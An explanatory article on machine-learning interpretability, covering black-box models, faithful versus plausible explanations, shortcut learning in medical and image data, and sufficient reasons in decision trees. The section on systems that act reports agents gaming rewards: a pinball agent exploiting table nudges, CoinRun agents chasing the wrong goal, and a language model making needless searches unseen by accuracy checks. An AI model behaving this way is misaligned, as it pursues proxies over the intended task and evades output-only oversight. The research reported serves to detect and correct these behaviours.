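# Why interpretability matters: black-box models and when a system's stated reasons can be checked

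## What does it mean for a model to be interpretable?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from its input to its output. Banks, courts, hospitals and public agencies now use models to make decisions about people, or to advise the officials who make them, and in many cases nobody wrote the rule the model follows. Researchers broadly agree that someone should be able to understand these systems, but they agree much less about what "understand" means or who needs to understand them.

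### Models that learn from examples

A learned decision-maker follows a rule that a computer fitted to data or rewards, whereas a conventional program follows instructions that a person wrote. For example, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, used Swiss records on unemployed people to derive a rule for assigning each person to a labour market programme, with the aim of raising the average chance of employment. The researchers chose the goal and the kind of rule they would accept, and an algorithm searched for a good rule of that kind.

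A feature is one item of information that a model receives about a case, such as a jobseeker's age or the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. (Researchers who study neural networks also use "feature" to mean a pattern that forms inside the network during training.) In supervised learning, the most common set-up, developers collect past cases together with the right answers, such as loan files marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and split them at random into two parts. They train the model on one part, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs come close to the recorded answers. They then test the model on the other part and usually score it by its performance on those unseen cases. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that the common scores are calculated from only the predictions and the correct answers,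 so they do not measure how the model arrived at a prediction.

A decision tree is a model made of branching questions about features, such as whether a patient's blood pressure exceeds 150. Each answer leads to another question or to a final output. A neural network is a model that passes numbers through layers of simple connected units called neurons. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Large commercial networks have billions of weights.

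### Two kinds of black box

A model is a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates two causes. Some models are too complicated for any human to comprehend, and others are proprietary, meaning that a company keeps the function secret. Her chief example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, yet Rudin cites evidence that its formula is not complicated. Outsiders cannot read the formula and may not even be able to run test cases through it. When a model is public but complicated, anyone can list its variables and study its general form but may still be unable to say why it gave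 a particular answer.

Publishing a model's code removes secrecy but doesn't make the model any less complex. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) compares a deep neural network (one with many layers) to a pseudo-random number generator, a program that follows fixed steps to produce numbers that look random. Anyone with the code could in principle predict the next number, but in practice nobody can do so just by reading it. *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* adds a third barrier, technical illiteracy. Published code helps only people who can read code, which most borrowers and defendants cannot.

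The two causes are also related. Rudin observes that competitors could easily reverse-engineer a short secret formula, so a company that profits from secrecy has an incentive to make its model complicated.

### What there is to understand

Lipton looked at how machine learning papers used the word "interpretable" and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. One group concerns transparency, which means understanding the mechanism itself, and he distinguishes between transparency of the whole model, of its parts and of the training procedure.

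A whole model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation by hand, using the inputs and parameters, in a reasonable time. Rudin gives a lending rule that would meet this standard. It refuses a loan if the applicant has a short credit history and at least one bad past trade (the industry's word for a credit account), or at least four bad past trades, or at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. Once "short" and "high" are defined, a clerk with the applicant's file could apply the rule in a minute.

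Any type of model can become too large to interpret. Lipton notes that a decision tree may be enormous even when the path for a single case is short. If every path contains 20 yes-or-no questions, the tree has more than a million end points, so a person can check one decision in 20 steps but could not review the whole tree. He therefore argues that neither decision trees nor linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, are inherently interpretable. A deep tree may well be less transparent than a small neural network.

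*Decomposability* means that each part of the model has a meaning of its own. A node in a tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", which a doctor can understand without seeing the rest of the tree. The features themselves must make sense, which rules out models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs. Even then, a part's meaning can depend on which other features the model includes. Lipton warns that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also receives indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. This is probably because frail people get vaccinated more often, so without those indicators the vaccination weight also reflects the effect of frailty. A reader who took a positive weight at face value would conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

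*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the procedure that produced the model. For a linear model, training provably reaches a single best solution, provided that no feature merely duplicates others, so two analysts who fit it to the same records get the same weights. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning offers no comparable guarantee, and that its training methods work impressively although no one fully understands how. This kind of transparency helps an engineer who must retrain a model on new data, but it is of almost no use to a rejected borrower.

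A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model on heavily engineered inputs still has a guaranteed solution, but its parts no longer have a plain meaning. A neural network often works on raw words or pixels, which a reader can understand even if the layers between input and output mean nothing to them.

A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a trained model's decision, produced afterwards by some means other than reading the model's own rule. Developers may train a second model to write sentences about the first, draw a heat map over the parts of an image that most affect the output, or fit a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case. They may also show similar examples. A classifier that labels a tumour malignant could display the past tumours that it represents with the most similar internal numbers, and a doctor could then judge whether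 the comparison is sensible without knowing how the classifier works. Post hoc explanation appeals to developers because they can keep whichever model predicts best. Lipton remarks that human beings are interpretable only in this sense, since the process by which a person decides may, for all anyone knows, be separate from the process by which she explains.

### The model or its reader?

Lipton counts post hoc explanation as a form of interpretability, but Rudin reserves the term for models whose form is constrained by their designers so that they are "useful to someone" or respect what experts know of the domain. Designers might require, for example, that the predicted risk never falls as a given feature rises. Rudin denies that an all-purpose definition is possible. For example, sparsity, meaning the use of few features, often helps with tables of data because people can hold only about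 seven items in mind at once, but limiting the number of pixels makes no sense for photographs.

Researchers in 2026 still disagree about whether interpretability depends on who is interpreting, as her word "someone" suggests. Gambhir and colleagues treat interpretability as primarily a matter of a model's form. Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant, because a physicist understands the shape of the equation. They use "explainability" for the further step of connecting a model to existing knowledge of the field. Yet they also call their definition of interpretability subjective, because the designer or user decides what he or she can interpret.

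In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) define interpretability relative to a particular reader. Ordinary training looks for parameters that minimise a model's error. They add the condition that the model must be interpretable to its reader, who may be an expert, a group of people or another AI system. For a reader with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, they propose three premises. First, the model must apply a concept such as "round" as the reader does. Second, the concepts alone must determine the output, so if a model labels a picture "apple" because the object is small and round, changing the background cannot change the label. Third, the model must combine concepts only in ways that the reader can work through, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions. They present this as a proposal and describe the formal conditions for interpretability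 as an open question.

In the apple example, whether the background alters the label is a fact about the model, regardless of who is looking, but whether a rule is too long depends on the reader and the time available. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) makes the reader's side measurable by translating the model's inputs and outputs into terms the user knows and then testing whether the user can predict what the model will do. The two views are less opposed than they look, because a model's structure limits what anyone could understand of it, while the reader's knowledge, time and access determine how much of that a given person does understand. The COMPAS formula, for example, is available to its vendor but not to a defendant.

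A workable definition is that a model is interpretable if a person can follow its own workings well enough to say why it gave an output. Lipton asks that every claim of interpretability specify what the term means. The claim should probably also specify who can follow the model.

### Stated rationales, faithful and plausible

Someone who asks why a system made a decision will usually get a stated rationale. If the model is interpretable, the rationale can be the rule that the model executed, so a lender can show a refused applicant the condition that her file met. If the model is a black box, the rationale may come from a second method, such as a simple model that analysts fit to the black box's outputs. A language model, a neural network that produces text, can also write its own rationale, such as a paragraph about why it advised against the loan. But a fluent explanation may come from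 a different system than the one that made the decision. Lipton describes a project in which one model chose actions and a separate model, trained on explanations that human players had given, described the strategy in words. Those explanations might not describe the first model's decisions, "however plausible they appear".

That last remark depends on the difference between faithful and plausible explanations. A *faithful* explanation names the factors that produced the output, while a *plausible* one convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Lipton recalls that admissions officers have attributed decisions to qualities like "leadership" when, according to journalists and social scientists, the word often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Some tests of explanations measure only plausibility. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites HateExplain,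 a benchmark for which annotators highlighted the words in a text that could justify their own decisions. An explanation that matches those highlights resembles human reasons, but the model may have used different ones.

An explanation may not give the reason a model used, even if it agrees with the model's outputs. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never receives a person's race. Both features correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with the rule that people are predicted to be arrested because they are black. That rule would be a false account of the first model's computation, which doesn't use race as an input.

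Researchers cannot observe a complex model's reasons directly, and according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rely on indirect measures whose results vary across tasks and models. Two requirements for checking an explanation still seem sound. First, the explanation must make a definite claim, because faithfulness can only be assessed against one (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). "The model considered your finances" is too vague to test, but "the model would have approved the loan if you had one fewer late payment" can be tested. Second, the check must be able to refute the explanation (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The same paper treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, so a check may show that an explanation is only partly faithful.

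A rationale can also be true but incomplete. Rudin reports that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to weigh separately, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. A true statement that age and past offences raised the score could still mislead a judge who assumes that the score also reflects the current charge. How much a rationale must include depends on what the person wants to know. Four bad past trades are enough for the lending rule to refuse any applicant, so that condition fully explains the refusal to an applicant who has them, but it would not tell a regulator how the lender treats everyone else.

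A faithful explanation can still reveal a bad reason for a decision. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments that used training data with misleading cues planted in it. The paper concludes that a higher fidelity score would show only that an explanation better captures the model's current decision process. The model might still rely on the wrong evidence. Bearth and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which unemployed women gain more from vocational training and unemployed men gain more from computer courses. A rule designed only to increase employment would send every woman to vocational training and every man to a computer course. Anyone can read that rule, and it describes exactly what the system does, but the agency that runs the programmes may still find it unfair.

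## If a model is accurate, why does it matter how it decides?

A test score depends only on a model's outputs, so two rules that give the same output on every test case get the same score, and nobody can tell from the score which rule the model learned. The difference matters once the rules disagree on a case, which may not happen until the model is making real decisions.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the problem with a toy task in which a model must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The moons are smaller than the stars and tend to appear in different parts of the frame, so a model could get the right answers from shape, the number of white pixels or location. People normally use shape, which is also the intended concept, meaning the feature the designers wanted the model to use. A standard neural network trained on these pictures used location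 instead. Location is a *shortcut*, a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not the intended concept.

Testing a model on pictures it hasn't seen does not reveal a shortcut if those pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. Developers usually split one collection at random, so a coincidental pattern found throughout the collection appears in both the training and test sets.

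### How a wrong rule scores 98%

Suppose that 50 of 100 photographs show people smiling, and that a watermark happens to appear on 49 of those 50 and on only 1 of the others. A rule that ignores faces and answers "smiling" whenever there is a watermark gets 98 of the 100 right. In a new collection of the same size and mix, where watermarks are unrelated to smiles and appear on half the pictures in each group, the same rule gets 50 right, no better than a coin toss. In both collections, the rule is wrong about every smiling picture without a watermark and every unsmiling picture with one, but the first collection has only two such pictures and the second has 50.

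A rule that examined mouths would do equally well on both collections. But if it were 96% accurate, a developer who chose between rules only by their scores on the first collection would reject it.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built training data with this imbalance, including a set of celebrity portraits in which the strength of a watermark matches the label in 98% of cases. They used 800 pictures for training and set aside 200 for validation, the stage when developers choose between versions of a model. Each kind of exception (a smile with a faint watermark, or no smile with a strong one) appeared in 8 training pictures and 2 validation pictures, so a model that used only the watermark would get 4 of the 200 validation pictures wrong. Training doesn't necessarily stop a network from using the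 watermark either, because a large network can memorise the 16 exceptions and use the watermark for everything else. Delzer and Bender add that neural networks tend to rely on the simplest cue that predicts the answer.

### The pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project compared machine learning methods for predicting whether a patient with pneumonia would die, with the aim of admitting high-risk patients to hospital and treating low-risk patients as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. The project scored models by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one dataset the neural network reached 0.86, against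 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. On a second dataset the network led by only about 0.02.

The researchers nevertheless decided that the neural network was too risky to use on patients, because of a rule they found in a second model. This was a rule-based system trained on the same data, which was less accurate but had rules that people could read. According to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, it learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

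The project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule therefore described the records correctly, but the project wanted to predict risk before anyone had decided on treatment. If a model rated asthmatic patients as low-risk, hospitals might send them home without the care that had made their risk low.

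Testing on more of the same records could not have revealed the danger. The asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same prompt care, so a model that rated them as high-risk, as a hospital would want when deciding whom to admit, would have been less accurate on the test than one that rated them as low-risk. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future care could properly use the asthma pattern, since it would want to know what happens to patients under the care they actually get. Whether the pattern is an error depends on the model's purpose, which an accuracy score does not reflect.

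Caruana and colleagues never read the rule that asthma lowers risk in the neural network. They inferred that the network had learned it too, because both models had trained on the same data and the network was more accurate. That inference is reasonable, but they report no direct check. They knew how to repair the network, for example by retraining it without the asthmatic patients or removing asthma from the features, but they decided against using it because it might have learned other patterns like this one. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, so the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but an analyst could correct it by changing a single weight.

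About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a newer kind of readable model, which has a separate graph of risk for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and adds up the values. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to patients with a history of chest pain, two patterns that the original project had not recognised. (In his 2017 account, Caruana names heart disease instead of chronic lung disease.) The researchers suspect that early and aggressive care explains these patterns too, but they say someone would need to investigate before editing the model.

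The graph for heart rate also had an odd shape, and inspection showed that the dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the data had apparently treated every rate in that range as normal and recorded it as zero.

The researchers found the asthma rule only because one of the project's models was readable, and that model was neither the most accurate nor their first choice. If they had trained only neural networks, the scores would have been the same and nobody would have had a reason to ask about asthma. The patterns for lung disease and chest pain went unnoticed for two decades because the rule-based system had produced no rules about them.

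### Clever Hans

Researchers often call this kind of failure the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. A commission of experts apparently verified his performance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recounts that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions whose answers they did not know, and Hans failed. The horse had been responding to slight changes in the questioner's posture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also mentions facial expressions and reports that Hans could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face.

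A well-known machine counterpart appears in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The paper examined two classifiers trained on a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique for summarising the contents of an image. Both scored very well on the test set for categories such as "horse" and "car". The paper then used heat maps to show which parts of an image contributed to each classifier's decision. For pictures of horses, the maps highlighted the horse and its rider for the neural network, but mainly the lower left corner, where some pictures had a copyright tag, for the Fisher vector classifier.

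About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers cut it out, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" output became much weaker, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The benchmark's organisers and users had overlooked the tags for years. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a program had collected the photographs from Flickr, where pictures of horses very often had copyright marks.

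The neural network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of the others. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through the heat maps by eye, and found it only after a program had sorted the maps into groups.

A more famous example is much less reliable. In the usual version, an army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs and later discovers that it has learned to recognise cloudy weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which disagree about whether the network had picked up the weather, the time of day or the way the film was developed, and finds no primary source for any of them. The story probably grew out of a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference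 in the 1960s. The same essay corrects a popular anecdote about a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The classifier was real, but researchers had deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice.

### Shortcuts in recent medical data

Researchers still find shortcuts in data they rely on. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists examples from many fields, including hospital identifiers in medical images, patterns in language model prompts and the noise of particular sensors. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that even large pretrained models for examining tissue samples pick up differences between scanners and between laboratories' preparation methods, which makes their diagnoses less accurate.

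Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for shortcuts in recordings that researchers use to develop speech-based diagnosis. Other researchers had already found that a classifier could detect Alzheimer's disease in one collection with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts alone. Jouaiti and Ma trained the same type of classifier on five further collections, using the full recordings and then only the parts without speech. The table gives their results for one standard set of 88 acoustic features. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

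| Collection | What the classifier predicted | F1, full recording | F1, silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 0.68 | 0.71 |

If the classifiers relied on how patients speak, they should have performed much worse once the speech was removed. They did perform worse on MDVR-KCL, but removing speech made almost no difference on NeuroVoz, and on TORGO the silent parts gave better results. Everyone in the UCLASS collection stutters, so the researchers had the classifier predict where each recording was made instead, which it could do from the background alone. A likely explanation for the results on the other collections is that patients and healthy volunteers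 were recorded with different microphones, in different rooms or with different settings.

The TORGO figures should be read with some caution because the collection has only 15 speakers, so a test on a fifth of them covers about three people. Jouaiti and Ma also say that they have not identified the cues or shown that all of the performance comes from them. Loudness seemed to be the most important cue for TORGO, so they adjusted all its recordings to the same level, and the classifier then scored 0.92 on the silent parts.

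Delzer and Bender compared five methods for removing a suspected shortcut, using deliberately imbalanced data and one naturally imbalanced medical dataset. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistently effective. In this method, a program alters a picture just enough to change the model's answer, and a person who knows the subject judges whether the picture now really shows something different. If the program changed the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" only by strengthening a watermark, the altered picture goes into the training data with the label "not smiling". Bender helped develop this method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

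The obstacles the study describes are probably more useful to know about than its ranking. Most of the methods need someone to label which training pictures contain the misleading cue, which is rarely practical. Automatic labeling, based on the program that had found the blue padding, struggled with complicated cues and with very rare exceptions. The validation data also contained so few exceptions that the researchers found it hard to tell which corrected version of a model was best.

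### Systems that act

A shortcut makes a classifier assign wrong labels, but it can make a system that takes actions skilled at the wrong task. Developers often train such systems, called agents, by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outcomes instead of supplying the right answer for each case. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a neural network that outscored humans at a pinball video game without using the flippers. It nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely, whereas a real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few strong shoves.

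Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards in training, so the rewards didn't favor learning one over the other. The researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. They consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent can do more damage.

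A success rate can hide the problem. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. An agent that runs to the right will pick up some coins by accident, so the standard agent's rate alone doesn't show that it partly understood the goal. The small difference between the two agents may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it.

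Language models also act when developers connect them to tools such as web search. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 500 factual questions, where a web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, where running code is useful. They put a tag resembling a web-index reference before every factual question. The tag had no bearing on whether a search was necessary, and the model's reward depended only on its final answer.

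The researchers then gave the model simpler mathematics problems, each with and without the tag. The rate of search calls was 0.9% without the tag and 40.1% with it. Accuracy barely changed, from 84.4% without the tag to 83.0% with it, so anyone checking only the answers would have seen little sign that the model was searching the web. A model trained without the tag searched in 1.5% of cases when the tag was present, which indicates that the behavior came from training and not from the tag's wording. Other cues reduced accuracy more. After the model was trained with an instruction to put the final answer between special markers, its accuracy on the same problems was 93.4% without the instruction and 81.6% with it.

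The habit did not form in every condition. Putting cues that suggested programming before the mathematics problems in training caused little unnecessary use of code on factual questions. During training, the model had improved a great deal on the factual questions but hardly at all on the mathematics, so Yang and colleagues suggest that a model links a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. How often the cue and the tool appeared together also mattered. With the answer-marker instruction, the extra searches largely vanished when only 70% of the training examples containing it were paired with the search tool. These results come from one fairly small model and a single training run per condition, so the 70% figure may not hold elsewhere.

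Yang and colleagues removed the habit by having a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and penalizing those that were not. This brought the search rate on the simpler problems down to 0.2%. To do this, they had to examine the steps the model took as well as its answers.

### Would wider testing be enough?

Sometimes a better test is all that developers like these need. If a model will only be used on cases like those in its test set, its score is a fair estimate of how often it will be right, whatever rule it follows. A shortcut doesn't make the model less accurate if it works in all those cases. For example, an insurer could rely on the pneumonia network's score if its customers kept receiving the same care.

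If conditions may change, a test can still expose a shortcut by breaking the link between the cue and the answer. Pfungst did this by choosing questioners who did not know the answers. Developers can also break the link during training. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level.

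These remedies worked because someone had already thought of the relevant cue. CoinRun generates its levels by program, so the original training levels differed in many ways, but that variety did not help because the coin was always in the same place. In the task with stars and moons, a test with shapes of random size would expose a model that counts white pixels but not one that goes by location. A tester who had thought only of size would wrongly conclude that the second model recognises shapes.

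Testing every combination of inputs is feasible only for very small problems. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, but 46, the number in the pneumonia data, would give about 70 trillion. A tester could instead change one feature at a time in each patient's record and see whether the predicted risk rises or falls. This takes little work for a table with named features, and it might well have revealed the asthma pattern in the neural network without anyone examining the network's internals. It would miss effects that depend on two or more features together, and it is much harder to apply to photographs, where the meaningful cue may be a watermark or a shade of blue spread over thousands of pixels.

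Some tests also require data that nobody can ethically collect. To measure how asthmatic patients with pneumonia fare without prompt treatment, a hospital would have to withhold it. Caruana and colleagues note that altering patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical, so developers have to learn from existing records, which reflect the effects of past treatment.

People need less foresight to check a model they can read. Nobody on the pneumonia project had planned to investigate asthma, and Caruana says a person needs no medical background to question the rule after reading it. Explaining why the rule held in the records, and why acting on it would be dangerous, still required doctors who knew how hospitals treat people with asthma.

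## How does a decision tree show its reasons?

Decision trees are the standard example of a model that people can read, because anyone who has the tree can write down the questions and answers that led to a particular decision.

Suppose a lender approves a loan if at least two of three things are true: the applicant has a steady income (x1), has no missed payments (x2) and has savings (x3). Each feature is 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't, so (1,0,1) is someone with a steady income and savings who has missed a payment. There are eight possible kinds of applicant, and the lender approves four of them. A program given only these eight cases and the lender's decisions can recover the rule as a tree.

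### Learning the tree

The usual method works from the top down. As Upadhya and Cohen (2025) describe in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, the program looks for the question that best separates the outcomes, divides the data accordingly, and then repeats the process within each group. CART, a widely used algorithm of this type, can compare questions by their Gini impurity, which measures how mixed a group is. If a fraction p of a group is approved, its impurity is

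1 − p² − (1 − p)²

A group's impurity is the chance that two random draws from it, with replacement, have different outcomes. It is 0 when everyone in the group has the same outcome and 0.5 when the group is evenly divided between two outcomes. A question's score is the average impurity of the groups it creates, weighted by their size.

The eight applicants are evenly divided between approvals and refusals, so the impurity at the root, or top of the tree, is 0.5. Splitting on x1 puts the four applicants with a steady income in one group, with three approvals and one refusal, and the four without in another, with one approval and three refusals. Each group has an impurity of 1 − (3/4)² − (1/4)² = 0.375, so the average is also 0.375. Splitting on x2 or x3 would give the same score. Here the program breaks the tie by choosing x1 because it comes first.

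The program then looks at the four applicants with a steady income. If it splits them on x2, the two with no missed payments are both approvals, so their impurity is 0. Of the two who have missed a payment, one is an approval and one a refusal, so their impurity is 0.5. The average is 0.25, and splitting on x3 would again have given the same result. Splitting the mixed pair on savings then brings the impurity to 0. The other side of the tree is a mirror image. Without a steady income, a missed payment means refusal, and savings decide the remaining two cases. The finished tree has five questions and six end points.

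In real data, most features are numbers, so the program also has to choose thresholds, such as an income of 30,000. Similar applicants may have had different outcomes, in which case an end point usually gives the most common outcome.

The method is called greedy because it picks the best question at each step without looking ahead. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) notes that this can produce a worse tree overall, especially when developers allow only a few levels. For example, a lender might approve people who have either a steady income or savings but not both. Asking about income alone leaves two groups, each evenly split between approvals and rejections, and so does asking about savings. Neither question appears to help, even though the two together settle every case. Developers accept this risk because finding the best tree is NP-hard, meaning no known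 method is fast on every dataset.

### Reading a decision from its path

To explain the decision on applicant (1,0,1), a clerk follows her path down the tree, which is the sequence of conditions her answers satisfy. She has a steady income, has missed a payment and has savings, so the lender approves the loan.

The path is faithful by construction because it is the computation. The program made these three comparisons, in this order, and no others. An explanation from a second model must be tested to show that it matches the first, but with a path, someone only has to check that the clerk copied it correctly. Applicants who give the same answers are also guaranteed the same decision.

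Still, it would be strange to tell the applicant in a letter that she got the loan because she has a steady income, has missed a payment and has savings, since she would have got it even if she had not missed a payment. A refusal letter copied from the path can be stranger. Applicant (1,0,0) has a steady income but has missed a payment and has no savings. All three facts are on her path, so the letter would list her steady income as a reason for refusing her.

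Both letters would describe the computation accurately. The program did check whether applicant (1,0,1) had missed a payment, and the answer determined which question came next but had no effect on the outcome. A path therefore records the checks the program made, which may include some that did not affect the decision.

### Sufficient reasons

Logic offers a way to separate the conditions that matter from those that don't. A *sufficient reason* is a set of feature values that fixes the model's output whatever the other features are. Let f be the model, v the applicant's values and S a set of features. S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(v) if, for every possible applicant x:

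if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any feature from it would break the guarantee. (Many researchers use "sufficient reason" only for the minimal ones.)

For applicant (1,0,1), the set {x1, x3} is a sufficient reason, because only x2 can vary and the lender approves both (1,0,1) and (1,1,1). Income alone is not enough, because the lender refuses (1,0,0), and neither is savings alone, because it refuses (0,0,1). So {x1, x3} is minimal. Her full path, like every path, is also a sufficient reason, but it is not minimal. The table compares each path in the loan tree with the conditions that are enough for the same decision.

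| Path | Decision | Conditions that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Income, no missed payments | Approve | Income, no missed payments |
| Income, missed payment, savings | Approve | Income, savings |
| Income, missed payment, no savings | Refuse | Missed payment, no savings |
| No income, no missed payments, savings | Approve | No missed payments, savings |
| No income, no missed payments, no savings | Refuse | No income, no savings |
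| No income, missed payment | Refuse | No income, missed payment |

Four of the six paths contain a condition that makes no difference, and half of the eight applicants follow one of those paths. Reordering the questions would not remove the problem completely. Applicants (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1) each have only one minimal sufficient reason, the two things in their favour. A tree with no redundant conditions would need a separate path for each of these three reasons. Applicant (1,1,1) would match all three paths, but a tree sends each applicant down exactly one, so no such tree can exist.

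A path can also omit some of the sufficient reasons for a decision. Applicant (1,1,1) has three minimal sufficient reasons, but her path contains only the first, income and no missed payments. She would not learn from it that her savings would have made up for a missed payment. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a tree's decision about a patient called Susan follows from her age and blood type, and also from her age and weight.

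Someone refused a loan may care more about what would have changed the decision. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that could change the output if they took other values. Applicant (1,0,0) has two, because either a clean payment record or savings alone would have been enough to get her the loan. A minimal sufficient reason always includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation.

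The definition of a sufficient reason assumes that all of the applicant's features are known. *ReasonX* (2026) argues that this definition is hard to extend to incomplete cases, because the output may depend on how the gaps are filled. If an applicant has a steady income and a missed payment but leaves the savings question blank, there is no decision to explain yet.

### How common redundant conditions are

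Izza and colleagues prove that a path can be longer than necessary by any factor. Their example is a rule that outputs 1 if at least one of m yes-or-no features is 1. A lender might use such a rule to send an application for manual review if it shows any of ten warning signs. At each question, a "yes" sends the application to review, and a "no" leads to a question about another sign until all ten have been checked. An application that shows only the last sign the tree checks therefore has a path with ten conditions, nine of which record absent signs, although the one present sign is enough to send it to review. This is true for any order of questions, so even the smallest possible tree has such a path.

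In the same paper, Izza and colleagues checked trees that other researchers had published. One of these, produced by software designed to find the best small tree, classifies finished games of tic-tac-toe by whether X has won. One path has five conditions: X holds the top right and bottom right, but not the centre, the top left or the bottom left. They tried all eight combinations of the last three conditions and found that the output never changed, so holding the two right-hand corners is sufficient for that output.

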